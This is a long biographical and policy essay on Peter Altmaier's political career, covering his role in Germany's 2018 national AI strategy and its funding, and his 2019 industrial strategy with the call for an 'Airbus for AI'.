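# Peter Altmaier: his career and his part in German AI policy

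## From law and the European Commission to Merkel's Chancellery, 1958–2018

Peter Altmaier, born on 18 June 1958, is a German politician in the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU). He served in Angela Merkel's cabinets from 2012 to 2021, first as Environment Minister, then as head of the Federal Chancellery (the chancellor's office), and finally as Minister for Economic Affairs and Energy. As economics minister, he shared responsibility for Germany's first national strategy on artificial intelligence, which the government adopted in November 2018, and called for a European AI company modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus.

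### Saarland and Brussels

Altmaier comes from Ensdorf in the Saarland, a small state on the French border, where his father worked as a coal miner and his mother as a nurse. He joined the Christian Democrats' youth organisation in 1974, while still at school, and the CDU in 1976, according to London Speaker Bureau's CV of him, *Peter Altmaier*. He then studied law at Saarland University. From 1981 to 1985 he held a scholarship from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to the CDU. The foundation later printed a short profile of him, *Die Chance, die Dinge zum Guten zu wenden*.

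German lawyers sit two state examinations, one at the end of university and one after a period of practical training. Altmaier passed them in 1985 and 1988 and took a certificate in European integration in between. Berlin Energy Transition Dialogue's *Peter Altmaier*, the fullest of his CVs, gives these dates and lists him as a research assistant at the university from 1985 to 1990, first in public and international law and then at its European Institute. Some online biographies date the research posts to 1995–2000. This is unlikely to be right, because he was a member of parliament by then and the European Investment Bank also places his university work after the first examination in 1985.

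In 1990 Altmaier moved to Brussels as an official of the European Commission. He ended his time there as secretary-general of the Administrative Commission on Social Security for Migrant Workers, from 1993 to 1994. Migrant workers, in this context, are people from one member state who work in another. Someone who has paid pension contributions in Germany, France and Luxembourg has claims under three national systems, and European rules determine which country insures that person and how to add up the years of contributions. The Administrative Commission, which has a representative from every member government, deals with questions about how to apply those rules. The technical post was a natural one for a lawyer from a region where many people commute across a border.

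### In the Bundestag, 1994–2012

Altmaier was elected to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in October 1994. Germans cast two votes, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party list, and he won his seat through the CDU's list in the Saarland. He held a list seat until 2009, when he won the constituency of Saarlouis, which a Social Democrat had held.

Altmaier first specialised in European law. According to a CV from his Interior Ministry years, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Peter Altmaier*, he sat on the Legal Affairs Committee from 1994, chaired its subcommittee on European law from 1998 to 2000 and spent about a decade on the committee for EU affairs. In 1999–2000 he was an alternate member, a stand-in for a full delegate, of the convention that drafted the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter lists civil, political and social rights that EU institutions must respect,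 as must member states when they apply EU law. He was also rapporteur on the Charter for the CDU/CSU, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union. He was an alternate again at the convention of 2002–03 on a European constitution. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitutional treaty in 2005, but much of its content returned in the Lisbon Treaty, which also made the Charter binding in 2009. From 2006 to 2011 he led Europa-Union Deutschland, an association that campaigns for a federal Europe.

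In domestic politics he took on more combative work, leading the CDU/CSU side of a parliamentary inquiry in 2002–03 into whether Gerhard Schröder's government had hidden the state of public finances before the 2002 election. He became the parliamentary group's legal adviser in 2004. When Merkel became chancellor in November 2005, he went to the Interior Ministry as parliamentary state secretary, a junior minister who keeps a seat in the Bundestag and answers there for the department. In 2009 he confirmed that the government, at Saudi Arabia's request, had given police protection to a Saudi cleric who was having heart treatment in Berlin, and the opposition attacked the decision. He also proposed changes to German migration policy and more development aid to reduce the reasons people flee their countries, as the broadcaster DW recalled in *Merkel's hands refugee crisis to Altmaier* (2015).

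After the 2009 election Altmaier became chief whip (First Parliamentary Secretary) of the CDU/CSU. He had to deliver majorities, which meant knowing before a vote who would break ranks and why, winning over as many doubters as he could, and agreeing the timetable with the other parliamentary groups. The euro crisis made this harder. Merkel's government needed parliament to approve loans and guarantees for Greece and other indebted states, sometimes within days, and part of her coalition did not want German taxpayers to stand behind foreign debts. Altmaier bargained with the potential rebels while also serving as the government's chief negotiator with the opposition Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens.

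In 2011 Altmaier supported the rescues but wanted stricter enforcement of the EU's limits on deficits and debt, and he wanted states that broke them to answer for it before the European Court of Justice. He also advised against a quick "haircut" for Greece, a cut in what it owed its creditors, because he expected holders of Italian and Spanish bonds to fear they would be next.

### Environment Minister, 2012–13

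Altmaier got his first cabinet post on 22 May 2012, when he replaced Norbert Röttgen as Environment Minister. Merkel had dismissed Röttgen days after he led the CDU to a heavy defeat in the 13 May election in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state.

He led the German delegation to the UN climate conference in Doha at the end of that year, where governments extended the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries, to 2020. In February 2013 he and the Economics Minister, Philipp Rösler, agreed on rules for fracking, which extracts gas by forcing liquid into rock under high pressure. The agreement did not become law before the election that autumn, and the Bundestag did not pass a fracking law until 2016. The 2012 cut in solar subsidies also came during his term. In September 2013 he called on companies to recover rare earths and other metals from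 old electronics so that Germany would depend less on imports from China. He took up supply and foreign dependence again, on a larger scale, as Economics Minister.

In the coalition talks after the 2013 election, he led the CDU/CSU side of the energy working group, opposite Hannelore Kraft of the SPD.

### Head of the Chancellery, 2013–18

On 17 December 2013 Merkel put Altmaier in charge of the Federal Chancellery. The head of the Chancellery prepares cabinet meetings, tries to settle disputes between ministries before they reach the cabinet, and monitors whether the ministries are doing what the coalition partners have agreed. The additional title of Federal Minister for Special Tasks brings a seat in cabinet without a department to run. The post's influence therefore comes from access to the chancellor and knowledge of what the other ministries are doing. Much of the work takes place out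 of public view.

As head of the Chancellery, Altmaier was also responsible for coordinating the intelligence services, which he had helped oversee in 2012 as chair of the responsible parliamentary panel. A separate commissioner, Klaus-Dieter Fritsche, took over the specialist post below him in January 2014. Altmaier took office during a dispute with Washington about spying by the US National Security Agency. In July 2015 WikiLeaks published what appeared to be summaries of intercepted conversations involving Merkel or senior officials, and Altmaier invited the US ambassador, John B. Emerson, to explain them. Another release soon afterwards contained Altmaier's telephone number. DW observed that he had kept a low profile during these months while handling the surveillance affair and the Greek bailout.

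In October 2015, up to 10,000 people a day were arriving in Germany, many of them refugees from war in the Middle East, and the government expected at least 800,000 over the year, according to DNA's *Angela Merkel puts ally in charge of refugee crisis as support wanes*. The states warned that their resources were close to breaking point. On 7 October the cabinet made Altmaier political coordinator of the government's response, and a new poll the same day put support for Merkel's conservatives at a four-month low, as Reuters reported in *Merkel bloc loses support to German rightwing party on refugee crisis* (2015).

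The division of labour was less clear-cut than it appeared in the headlines. Altmaier now led a team in the Chancellery and dealt with all the ministries involved. His deputy in this role was Helge Braun, who already managed relations with the states. The Interior Ministry under Thomas de Maizière kept day-to-day operations, and its own refugee committee gained new members, including Braun and the government's integration commissioner, Aydan Özoguz. A government spokesman called the suggestion that de Maizière had lost powers "rubbish". Bernd Riexinger of the opposition Left party said the minister "has been put in his place". The Christian Social Union, which wanted fewer arrivals, welcomed Altmaier's appointment.

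In a newspaper interview that month, Altmaier said Germany would not turn its back on anyone in need, but had to cut bureaucracy, decide asylum cases faster and send home more quickly those who did not need protection, according to Fox News' *German official need to streamline migrant policy but can cope with influx*. One result of the coordination was a joint unit of the Federal Employment Agency and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, two authorities that dealt with the same people one after the other. In *Preparing refugees for the labour market*, the Bundesregierung traced this decision to talks in which Merkel and Altmaier took part. The overall effect of the new arrangement is difficult to isolate. Arrivals fell steeply in 2016, but by then countries along the Balkan route had closed their borders and the EU had made its agreement with Turkey.

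### The Online Access Act

The other large piece of coordination from these years is a law on digital administration. Federal authorities, 16 states and some 11,000 municipalities each provide public services in Germany, and many had built websites that did not connect. On 14 October 2016 Merkel and the heads of the state governments, who were renegotiating financial relations between the federation and the states, agreed that citizens should be able to reach all online services through one central portal.

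The government presented its draft two months later. An amendment to Article 91c of the constitution allowed the federation to legislate on shared online access, and the Online Access Act (*Onlinezugangsgesetz*) used that power. It required the federation and the states to offer their suitable services online by the end of the fifth calendar year after the law's publication. *Gesetz zur Verbesserung des Onlinezugangs zu Verwaltungsleistungen* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2017) is dated 14 August 2017, so the deadline was 31 December 2022.

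Altmaier's part in this is unclear. The Interior Ministry answered the Left party's questions about the plans on the government's behalf in Bundesregierung's *Planungen zur Einführung eines Bund-Länder-Portalverbunds für Serviceportale des E-Governments* (2017). In the reply, which does not mention Altmaier, the ministry admitted that nobody could yet estimate what the law would cost. Agreements with the states and cabinet bills both pass through the Chancellery, so his office presumably dealt with this one, but that does not show that he shaped the law. Handelsblatt (2021) described the act as the blueprint for a joint "citizens' portal" that Merkel had promised. In June 2017 she called Germany "rather a developing country" in e-government, a remark that the legal scholar Jonas Botta quoted to the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines OZG-Änderungsgesetzes* (2023).

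The deadline passed with most of the work unfinished, though counts of the progress differ. Officials had grouped roughly 6,900 services into 575 bundles, and Botta reported that only 33 of these were available throughout the country by early 2023. According to the Bundesregierung's *Eckpunkte für eine moderne und zukunftsgerichtete Verwaltung* (2023), 97 of the federal government's own 115 services were online, but the states and municipalities carry out most of what citizens and companies need. A service that one city offered online might still require a visit to the office in the next. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, put the overall share at 19 per cent in *Digitization of administration*.

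Botta gave several reasons. Some laws still required a signature on paper, and statutes defined basic terms such as "income" differently, which made a common form hard to program. Shared technical standards were missing. The act also covered only access, so an authority could accept an application online and then process it on paper. As late as July 2026, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group wrote in *Ein bundesweites digitales Bürgerkonto* that people who move house can do much, but far from all, of the paperwork digitally.

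Altmaier bears little personal responsibility for this failure. He had left the Chancellery more than four years before the deadline and the government a year before it, and the auditors criticized the Interior Ministry in its role as coordinator. But Altmaier's job was to coordinate the work of the government that produced the law, which set a deadline for thousands of authorities before anyone had worked out the cost.

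### Acting finance minister, 2017–18

After the September 2017 election, Wolfgang Schäuble left the Finance Ministry to become president of the Bundestag. Altmaier became acting finance minister on 24 October 2017 and continued to run the Chancellery. As acting minister, he also held Germany's seat among the governors of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, and a similar role at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

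The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but Merkel's talks with the Free Democrats and the Greens collapsed in November, and a new coalition with the SPD took until March. A caretaker minister has the legal powers of the office but by custom leaves large new commitments to the next government, so Altmaier mostly kept the Finance Ministry running, without a regular budget for 2018. On 14 March 2018, Olaf Scholz of the SPD became Finance Minister, Helge Braun moved up to head the Chancellery, and Altmaier became Economics Minister.

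## How AI came into his portfolio, and the national strategy of 2018

When Altmaier took over the Economics Ministry in March 2018, no single ministry ran digital policy. His ministry had funded digital technology for years and ran the programmes for business. One of these, Trusted Cloud, put about €42 million into secure cloud computing between 2010 and 2016. The Research Ministry under Anja Karliczek (CDU) funded the science, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1988. The Labour Ministry under Hubertus Heil (SPD) dealt with the effects on jobs. The Transport Ministry was responsible for broadband and self-driving cars, and the Interior Ministry for digital administration, including the Online Access Act.

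The new coalition made Dorothee Bär of the Christian Social Union minister of state for digitalisation in the Chancellery, where she prepared meetings of a cabinet committee on digital policy and mediated between ministries. The Greens complained that she had very few powers and no budget. The federal government answered that each ministry led on digital matters in its own field, and left the next government to decide whether to change the post (Bundesregierung, 2021). The Chancellery also set up a department for digital policy under Helge Braun, so the office Altmaier had just left gained a say in his new field.

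Several ministries shared responsibility for AI. When the Greens sent the government 37 questions about AI in spring 2018, the Research Ministry replied on behalf of the others. The reply, dated 25 April, announced that the economics and research ministries would jointly lead work on a "master plan" for AI by the autumn (Bundesregierung, 2018). The Labour Ministry later joined them, and Altmaier, Karliczek and Heil submitted the finished strategy together. Germany now also has a separate Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, whose comments the Bundesrechnungshof (2025) included in an audit of digital administration. In December 2025, however, the Research Ministry still answered parliament's questions on AI in science on the government's behalf (Bundesregierung, 2025).

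### From the coalition agreement to Nuremberg

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the CDU, the Christian Social Union and the SPD promised a national research consortium for AI and a public AI centre run jointly with France, which they wanted to link to the master plan. The French government moved faster and presented an AI strategy in Paris at the end of March, where German officials first discussed the joint centre with their French counterparts. A month later the two sides had not yet discussed how to pay for it.

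Merkel questioned experts on AI on 29 May, and on 18 July the cabinet adopted *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an outline with 13 goals and a long list of possible measures. The paper provided no new money and required the ministries to cover any additional costs from their own budgets.

Over the next four months the ministries held expert forums and invited national associations to comment online. They did not agree the plan with the 16 states, although the states are responsible for the universities, where the government wanted to create new AI chairs. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 15 November at a retreat in Potsdam. By then it came with a promise of about €3 billion. The government presented it at its Digital Summit in Nuremberg in early December, where Altmaier also called for an "Airbus for AI".

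### Aims and measures

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) set three aims, which the cabinet ranked equally. The first was to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so keep Germany competitive. The second was for people to develop and use AI responsibly and for the good of society. The third was to fit AI into society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms" through public debate and active policy.

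The plan covers what the ministries called "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems such as recognising patterns, controlling a robot or interpreting speech. It does not cover "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities.

The measures fell into twelve fields. For research, the government promised at least 100 additional professorships and a network of at least twelve centres. It also planned innovation competitions, help for companies to use research results, and more capital for start-ups. Two fields concerned workers. One covered changes in the labour market, including the right of works councils to a say when an employer introduces AI, and the other covered training and recruiting specialists. The remaining six were AI in public administration, access to data, changes to the law, technical standards, cooperation at home and abroad, and dialogue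 with the public.

Altmaier's ministry took on much of the business side. Its best-known measure was the "AI trainers", advisers who would work from the ministry's existing centres for small and medium-sized companies. There were 25 of these centres by March 2019. The trainers were meant to reach at least 1,000 companies a year. Germany has well over two million small and medium-sized companies, so even seven years at that rate would reach far less than one per cent of them. The trainers could show companies what was possible, but there were too few to change how German industry worked.

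The ministry also planned to double the 2019 budget of EXIST, its programme for university start-ups, and to increase the supply of venture capital. In January 2019 it opened a competition for AI projects that drew about 130 bids, of which it planned to fund 16, according to the German government.

### The money

The €3 billion was federal money for the years 2018 to 2025. It consisted of €500 million from the 2019 budget and part of the planned increase in general research funding. Germany hoped this increase would help raise its spending on research and development to 3.5 per cent of economic output. The government expected companies, research bodies and the states to contribute at least as much again. By comparison, in April 2018 the government had put its total AI funding over the previous 30 years at a little more than €500 million.

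Altmaier's officials broke down the €500 million in the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Gesprächsvorbereitung* (2019), a briefing for a television debate on 7 March 2019. Only €50 million was to be paid out that year, and the other €450 million consisted of commitment authorisations, which allow a ministry to promise money now and pay it in later years. A ministry needs these to approve a three-year research project, for example, because most of the bills will arrive under budgets that parliament has not yet passed. In February 2019 the ministries could not use either sum because they first had to agree on a joint plan.

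The ministries did have some AI money of their own. For 2019, the Bundesregierung (2019) listed €61.5 million for the Research Ministry, €29.9 million for the Economics Ministry and less than €1 million for the Labour Ministry. With the €50 million, this comes to about €142 million in cash for the year.

*Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a Reuters article by Schimroszik, Shalal and Busvine (2018), reported that the federal government would spend €356 million on AI in 2019, citing a parliamentary reply that Handelsblatt had obtained. The article gave no breakdown. The sum covers one year, so it does not contradict the €3 billion. It is higher than the €142 million, probably because it includes other ministries or older programmes.

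How the ministries divided the new money is less certain. A regional newspaper reported in September 2019 that Karliczek's ministry would get €170 million and Altmaier's €150 million, but the CDU member of parliament Steier dismissed the article's claims as baseless in *KI-Standorte in RLP* (2019). In the same month, opposition members asked the federal government whether the €500 million was the only additional money planned up to 2023 (Bundesregierung, 2019).

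The budgets for 2020 and 2021 each provided another €500 million for AI, and the government's 2020 pandemic stimulus package added €2 billion. On 2 December 2020 the cabinet raised the AI funding target for 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion.

Spending fell far behind the target of €5 billion by the end of 2025. By May 2023 the ministries had paid out €1.28 billion, according to KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of AI companies, which complained that Germany had enough strategy papers and too little implementation. In March 2024 the Bundesregierung (2024) told parliament that it had made €3.5 billion in additional funds available since 2018, of which ministries had paid out about €1.97 billion and committed another €1.04 billion. Payments continued after that, so the final total is higher. But to reach the target, the ministries would have had to spend about €3 billion in 21 months,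 50% more than in the previous five years. Altmaier had left office by the end of 2021, and his successors were responsible for much of the delay.

### Criticism and results

Within weeks, researchers, entrepreneurs and investors criticised the strategy for lacking money and vision. The Greens in the Bundestag thought the government had described the challenges well but had set no priorities, target dates or indicators of progress. They could not tell where the €3 billion would go and found the plans with France unambitious. Business associations and the press pointed to the much larger sums that American and Chinese technology companies were investing.

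In its reply of February 2019, the government argued that the €3 billion covered only the federal budget, and that a fair comparison should include spending by the states and by companies. It added that most federal AI money in the United States was in the defence budget. The government also declined to rank the possible uses of AI. It said the technology was developing too quickly for anyone to predict which uses would matter most, and that a ranking would close off options.

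This is a reasonable argument against backing a single industry, but it does not explain the lack of measurable targets. The government could have set a goal for how many companies should be using AI by 2025 without choosing industries. Most of the figures in the strategy are for things the government would do or pay for, such as professorships, centres and company visits. In December 2019 opposition members were still asking whether the government had developed any indicators of success. They also noted that the €500 million was spread over twelve ministries (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019).

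The type of funding was also a problem. All the extra AI money in the 2019 budget was for projects, according to the Bundesregierung's *Regionale Verteilung der KI-Forschung in der außeruniversitären Forschungslandschaft*. Project grants run out after a few years, whereas professors usually have their posts for life. On the strategy's first anniversary, the digital industry association Bitkom (2019) called the implementation disappointing and said universities had advertised only 30 of the 100 promised professorships.

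The government later beat that target, counting 150 additional AI professorships in a reply that Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen* summarised. These include posts under a programme to attract leading researchers from abroad, which filled 20 chairs between 2020 and 2024.

Germany has made less visible progress towards its aim of becoming a leading centre for AI. The Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019) ranked the country fifth in the world for the number of AI publications, and in February 2024 the government still placed it among the top five. Germany was much further behind in business. Private investors put $2.3 billion into AI there in 2022, compared with $47.3 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University figures cited in a question to the Bundesregierung. In its answer, the government acknowledged that German companies had too little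 computing capacity for large AI models. Of the €1.54 billion it had invested in AI in 2022 and 2023, it could attribute €730 million to research and only €209 million to start-ups and smaller companies.

The critics were right that the sums were small by international standards, but a few hundred million euros more a year would not have closed such a large gap in private investment. The slow spending also suggests that the ministries would have struggled to use a larger budget well.

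### Altmaier's own view of AI

Altmaier set out his views on AI in *A moment to gain momentum*, an essay published in the second half of 2018 in The European Files, a magazine on EU policy. He called AI the most important key technology of the time. He cited a study for his ministry that forecast AI would add €32 billion to German manufacturing output over five years, a third of the sector's predicted growth, but German industrial production fell in both 2019 and 2020.

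Altmaier believed that a race in research had become "a race between economies", in which countries that had lost out under globalisation could gain and the winners could lose. He wrote that government could not decree innovation, but that European companies needed the means to make large investments, hire the best researchers and buy promising start-ups. He thought Europe already had good laboratories and young talent, and that the harder task was to put research to use and get access to data.

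Altmaier also wrote about people's fears, above all for their jobs. He argued that technical progress had always changed old occupations and created new ones, often better paid, and that Germany had to make sure the new jobs were created there. A national strategy for continuing training was meant to help workers adapt. He wrote that AI should improve working conditions "rather than replacing human labour", and that nobody should use data in ways that violated people's privacy or use automation to get around protective standards. In his view, AI would be justified only if it served humankind and human dignity.

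He gave a further reason for Europe to lead: "Whoever is the driver behind a development will also be able to control it." This is partly true of countries, since a country that buys its AI abroad depends on the supplier's prices, terms and technical choices. In the strategy, the ministries made a similar argument about computer hardware, that Europe could reliably protect its values only if it controlled the critical components itself.

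But Europe also has some control over technologies in which it does not lead. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, binds American companies that serve European customers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to foreign suppliers in the same way. The EU can enforce these rules because companies want to sell in its market.

The claim is even weaker if "control" means control over what an AI system does. The developers of a learning system choose its training data and training goal, but they do not write the rules it uses to make decisions. They may be unable to explain a particular result or predict the next one. The ministries themselves described many applications as a "black box" and promised research on making them understandable. Even a company ahead of all its rivals can have this problem, and the race Altmaier described gives it a reason to release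 a system before solving it.

That July, members of the Free Democrats, then in opposition, had raised a more extreme case in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, asking how the government would ensure that an AI kept "our" goals while it constantly improved itself (Brandenburg, Sattelberger and colleagues, 2018). Altmaier did not discuss this possibility in his essay, nor did he mention discrimination by automated systems, decisions that nobody can explain, or the use of AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. The government covered some of these risks in the key-points paper, where it called for verifiable systems, protection against manipulation and safeguards against unlawful discrimination. It did not plan for a loss of control over systems more capable than people, because it had limited the strategy to "weak" AI.

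Altmaier wanted Europeans to develop shared ethical principles for AI, but he did not say in the essay whether these should become binding law. For the television debate in March 2019, his officials gave him a line welcoming an EU expert group's voluntary draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than eight months before he left office, and most of the negotiations between member states took place under his successor.

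## The 2019 industrial strategy and the call for an "Airbus for AI"

Airbus began around 1970 as a French-German consortium for large passenger aircraft, a market then dominated by two American companies, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Governments paid much of the cost of developing new models. According to *Die Renaissance der Industriepolitik* (van Scherpenberg, 2019), Airbus also succeeded because the partners managed to combine their technical skills despite political rivalries, and because airlines wanted a second supplier so that they would not depend on an American monopoly. In 2018 and 2019 Altmaier repeatedly called for an "Airbus for AI", but did not always mean the same thing by it.

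### From self-driving cars to the battery model

In an interview with the French newspaper Le Figaro on 10 July 2018, Altmaier asked for "a new actor for artificial intelligence, like we did with Airbus". He wanted existing companies, especially carmakers, to help create it. Chrétien (2018) translated the quotation in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for three European think tanks. According to *Politik für die Maschinen* (Simon 2018), the new company was to compete with Google and other giants, above all in self-driving cars. Altmaier did not name a budget or an owner in either account.

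The think tanks rejected the idea at a conference in Paris the next day. They argued that aircraft are one industry, while AI is a generic technology with uses in almost every sector, so Europe needed better research, infrastructure and training across the whole economy more than a single giant company. This objection now looks only partly right, because a few American companies sell general-purpose AI models to customers in every sector, and training these models takes enormous amounts of capital, as developing an airliner does. But a company built around cars and driving data would not have prepared Europe for that market either.

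At the Digital Summit on 4 December 2018, Altmaier called for "a kind of Airbus for AI". He also urged German carmakers and the railway operator Deutsche Bahn to set up a joint mobility platform, which would collect vehicle data from them to train AI systems for transport, as Schimroszik and colleagues reported. He still did not say who would pay for the proposed AI company. Two weeks later, he and Bruno Le Maire, the French Minister of Economy and Finance, met in Paris and set up a working group on AI, according to the French and German economy ministries' *Franco-German press release* (2018).

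Altmaier first proposed a definite role for the state in February 2019, when he wrote in his draft industrial strategy that a direct public shareholding in an "AI-Airbus" appeared justified. Within weeks he suggested a large private company to develop marketable AI applications. Xu (2019), in *Meet China's AI Competition*, doubted that Germany could succeed by imitating countries so far ahead. Germany had 3 per cent of the world's AI companies, compared with 40 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in China. Xu recommended attracting American capital and specialists instead.

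Altmaier and Le Maire presented the last version of the proposal on 28 August 2019, at the summer meeting of the French employers' organisation Medef. They announced that they would apply the model of the European battery alliance to AI, according to Agence Europe's *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an "Airbus of artificial intelligence"*. Under this model, companies form a consortium and invest most of the money, and governments add subsidies. EU law normally restricts such aid, but the European Commission can allow it for an "important project of common European interest". For batteries, Le Maire expected a total investment of €5–6 billion, including up to €1.2 billion in public subsidies, according to Business Review, so companies would have carried about four-fifths of the cost. The carmaker PSA and its German subsidiary Opel had joined the battery project by May, according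 to Agence Europe's *European Battery Alliance*.

The AI plan had neither a set sum of money nor a list of companies. In Medef's *Demain l'Europe*, the record of the session, Le Maire proposes treating AI like batteries. Altmaier's recorded remarks do not mention AI, but he said German entrepreneurs were harder to convince of an active industrial policy than French ones. That was a serious obstacle to a plan that relied on companies for most of the money. The joint venture that grew out of the battery project opened a factory in northern France in 2023, but a year later it suspended its plans for a German one in Kaiserslautern.

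### The argument for state intervention

On 5 February 2019 Altmaier published the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy's draft *National Industrial Strategy 2030*. He began from the principle that companies should make their own decisions and that the state is not the better entrepreneur. But companies look after their own success rather than the country's. If every firm in a sector decides that a new technology is too risky, each decision may be sensible, yet the economy may still lose an industry that many others depend on. Altmaier wanted the state to promote or protect industry only in such cases, only temporarily, and only after other options had proved inadequate.

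He added a rule of proportionality, which allows the state to do more the greater a matter's economic importance. He thought subsidies and help in forming consortia were enough for battery cells, but that AI, internet platforms and self-driving cars might require the state to become a shareholder, as it had with Airbus.

The first part of this argument describes what economists call external effects, which are benefits or costs that a company does not take into account because they fall on others. It is harder to know in advance which technologies have such effects and whether public money will secure them. Altmaier offered no test of importance, and his long list of key industries included steel, chemicals, cars, armaments and 3D printing.

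Altmaier aimed to raise industry's share of gross value added, the value that businesses add to the materials and services they buy, to 25 per cent in Germany and 20 per cent in the EU by 2030. At the time, the share was about 23 per cent in Germany and averaged about 16 per cent in the EU. Germany's share has since fallen, and by the mid-2020s manufacturing made up about a fifth of its value added.

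Altmaier singled out AI in the draft, writing that its applications were presumably the greatest innovation since the steam engine because they affected every industry as well as private life. He added that no German company invested as much in AI as any one of the large American technology groups. Successful European start-ups turned to American investors as they grew and gradually became American companies. Van Scherpenberg agreed with this diagnosis but found no remedy in the draft, perhaps because the Finance Ministry had not taken part.

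Altmaier illustrated the stakes with the example of a future car. If its platform for autonomous driving came from the United States and its battery from Asia, Germany and Europe would lose more than half of the value added. He did not show the calculation, but one can be reconstructed from Le Maire's estimate that the battery makes up between a third and a half of an electric car's value. In a car worth €40,000, a battery at the lower end of that range would be worth about €13,300. The driving platform would then have to be worth more than €6,700, or a sixth of the car, for the total to pass half. At the upper end, the battery alone would be worth €20,000, half the value of the car. The example therefore supports building battery factories more strongly than creating an AI company.

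Some of what Altmaier feared has happened. Mercedes-Benz develops driving software with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Asian companies supply most of the batteries for European electric cars. But they make many of these batteries in Poland, Hungary and Germany, so part of the value added stays in Europe.

### Shareholdings, takeovers and mergers

Altmaier said that the sale of Kuka had left a lasting impression on him, according to DW's *Germany reveals plan to stop foreign takeovers* (2019). The Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea bought Kuka, an industrial robot maker in Augsburg, in 2016 after no German company had made a rival offer. Altmaier thought the government should forbid a takeover only to protect national security, including critical infrastructure. If the concern was losing technology, he wanted German companies to try first to outbid the foreign buyer, with encouragement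 from the state.

If nobody did, and the case was very important, the state could buy shares for a limited time through a new "participation facility". The government would report to parliament on its holdings and in principle sell an old stake for each new one. It had already taken a similar step in July 2018, when it had the state bank KfW buy 20 per cent of the electricity grid operator 50Hertz to keep out the Chinese company State Grid.

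The government had also begun to tighten its review of takeovers, which of all Altmaier's instruments had the clearest effect on AI companies. Until the end of 2018 it could examine a purchase only if the foreign buyer acquired at least 25 per cent of a company. On 29 December 2018, according to the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, it lowered this threshold to 10 per cent for defence companies and for civilian ones relevant to security, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and added media companies to the list. In May 2021 Altmaier's ministry extended the duty to report purchases so that it also covered companies developing certain AI systems, self-driving vehicles, robots and semiconductors, with a threshold of 20 per cent.

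Third, under the heading "size matters", Altmaier argued that only large companies could build airliners, railway systems or internet platforms for the world market, and that competition law prevented useful mergers because authorities focused too narrowly on national and European markets. He wanted European champions, companies big enough to compete with American and Chinese rivals. He named Siemens, ThyssenKrupp, the carmakers and Deutsche Bank as existing German champions.

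The next day, 6 February, the European Commission decided a test case by prohibiting the merger of the railway businesses of Siemens and the French company Alstom. The companies wanted to compete with CRRC, the much larger Chinese state-owned train maker, and supporters spoke of an "Airbus on rails". Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, feared that European railway operators would face a near-monopoly that could raise prices. Supporters were looking at the world market, where CRRC was a strong competitor, while the Commission was looking at Europe, where CRRC sold very little and the merger would have removed the rivalry between the two leading suppliers.

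Altmaier and Le Maire responded on 19 February with a joint paper, the French Ministry of Economy and Finance's *A Franco-German Manifesto for a European industrial policy* (2019). They asked the EU to give more weight to global and future competition in merger cases, and to consider whether a competitor was state-controlled or subsidised. They also suggested that the Council, where member states' ministers meet, might override the Commission in narrowly defined cases. Le Maire called European competition law "sometimes stupid", according to Agence Europe's *Franco-German manifesto for a European industrial policy capable of meeting challenges*.

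The manifesto was much more modest on AI than Altmaier's own draft from two weeks earlier. The ministers promised a research and innovation network but did not propose a joint company. They gave their working group four subjects: data sharing, cross-border test zones, the transfer of research to business, and technical and ethical standards.

The Council never received a power to override merger decisions, but German law gives the economics minister such a power. Altmaier used it in August 2019 to permit a joint venture between two makers of industrial bearings, Miba and Zollern. The Federal Cartel Office had prohibited the venture, and the Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, had advised against approval.

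### Critics, defenders and the revised version

Opposition politicians criticized the draft. Reinhard Houben of the Free Democrats called it "a planned economy at the end of the day" and demanded lower taxes and less bureaucracy. Bernd Riexinger of the Left accused Altmaier of handing more power to corporations, and Anton Hofreiter of the Greens wanted ecological and social goals instead of bigger companies. Smaller firms, which employ most German workers, feared they would lose out to the champions.

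Most economists objected too. Achim Wambach, president of the economic research institute ZEW and then also chairman of the Monopolies Commission, rejected the plan to loosen merger law. He argued that the existing rules already allowed mergers that left fair competition intact, and that consumers needed the authorities to step in when a merger did not. Alstom's 2021 takeover of the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier supports this view, since it created a large European champion under the old rules. The European Commission had approved the purchase on condition that Alstom sell some of its operations.

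Peter Bofinger, a former member of the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, partly defended Altmaier. The council's majority thought that politicians were unlikely to know enough about future technology to choose the right industries. In *Industrial policy* (2019), Bofinger shared some of the doubts about the draft and called both the 25 per cent target and a survival guarantee for large corporations questionable. But he thought the critics had avoided the main issue of how Germany should respond to China's industrial policy.

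The ministry's own scientific advisers had answered that Chinese policy preserved subsidised heavy industry, burdened the banks with bad loans and might stop working once China had caught up with the West. Bofinger found this too simple. China has since become the world's leading producer of electric cars and batteries, so the advisers seem to have underestimated it, though the subsidies also led to overcapacity and ruinous price wars. Bofinger wanted a European strategy centred on climate protection. Van Scherpenberg also thought the draft's real weakness was its national focus, since Germany alone was too small to compete with the United States and China.

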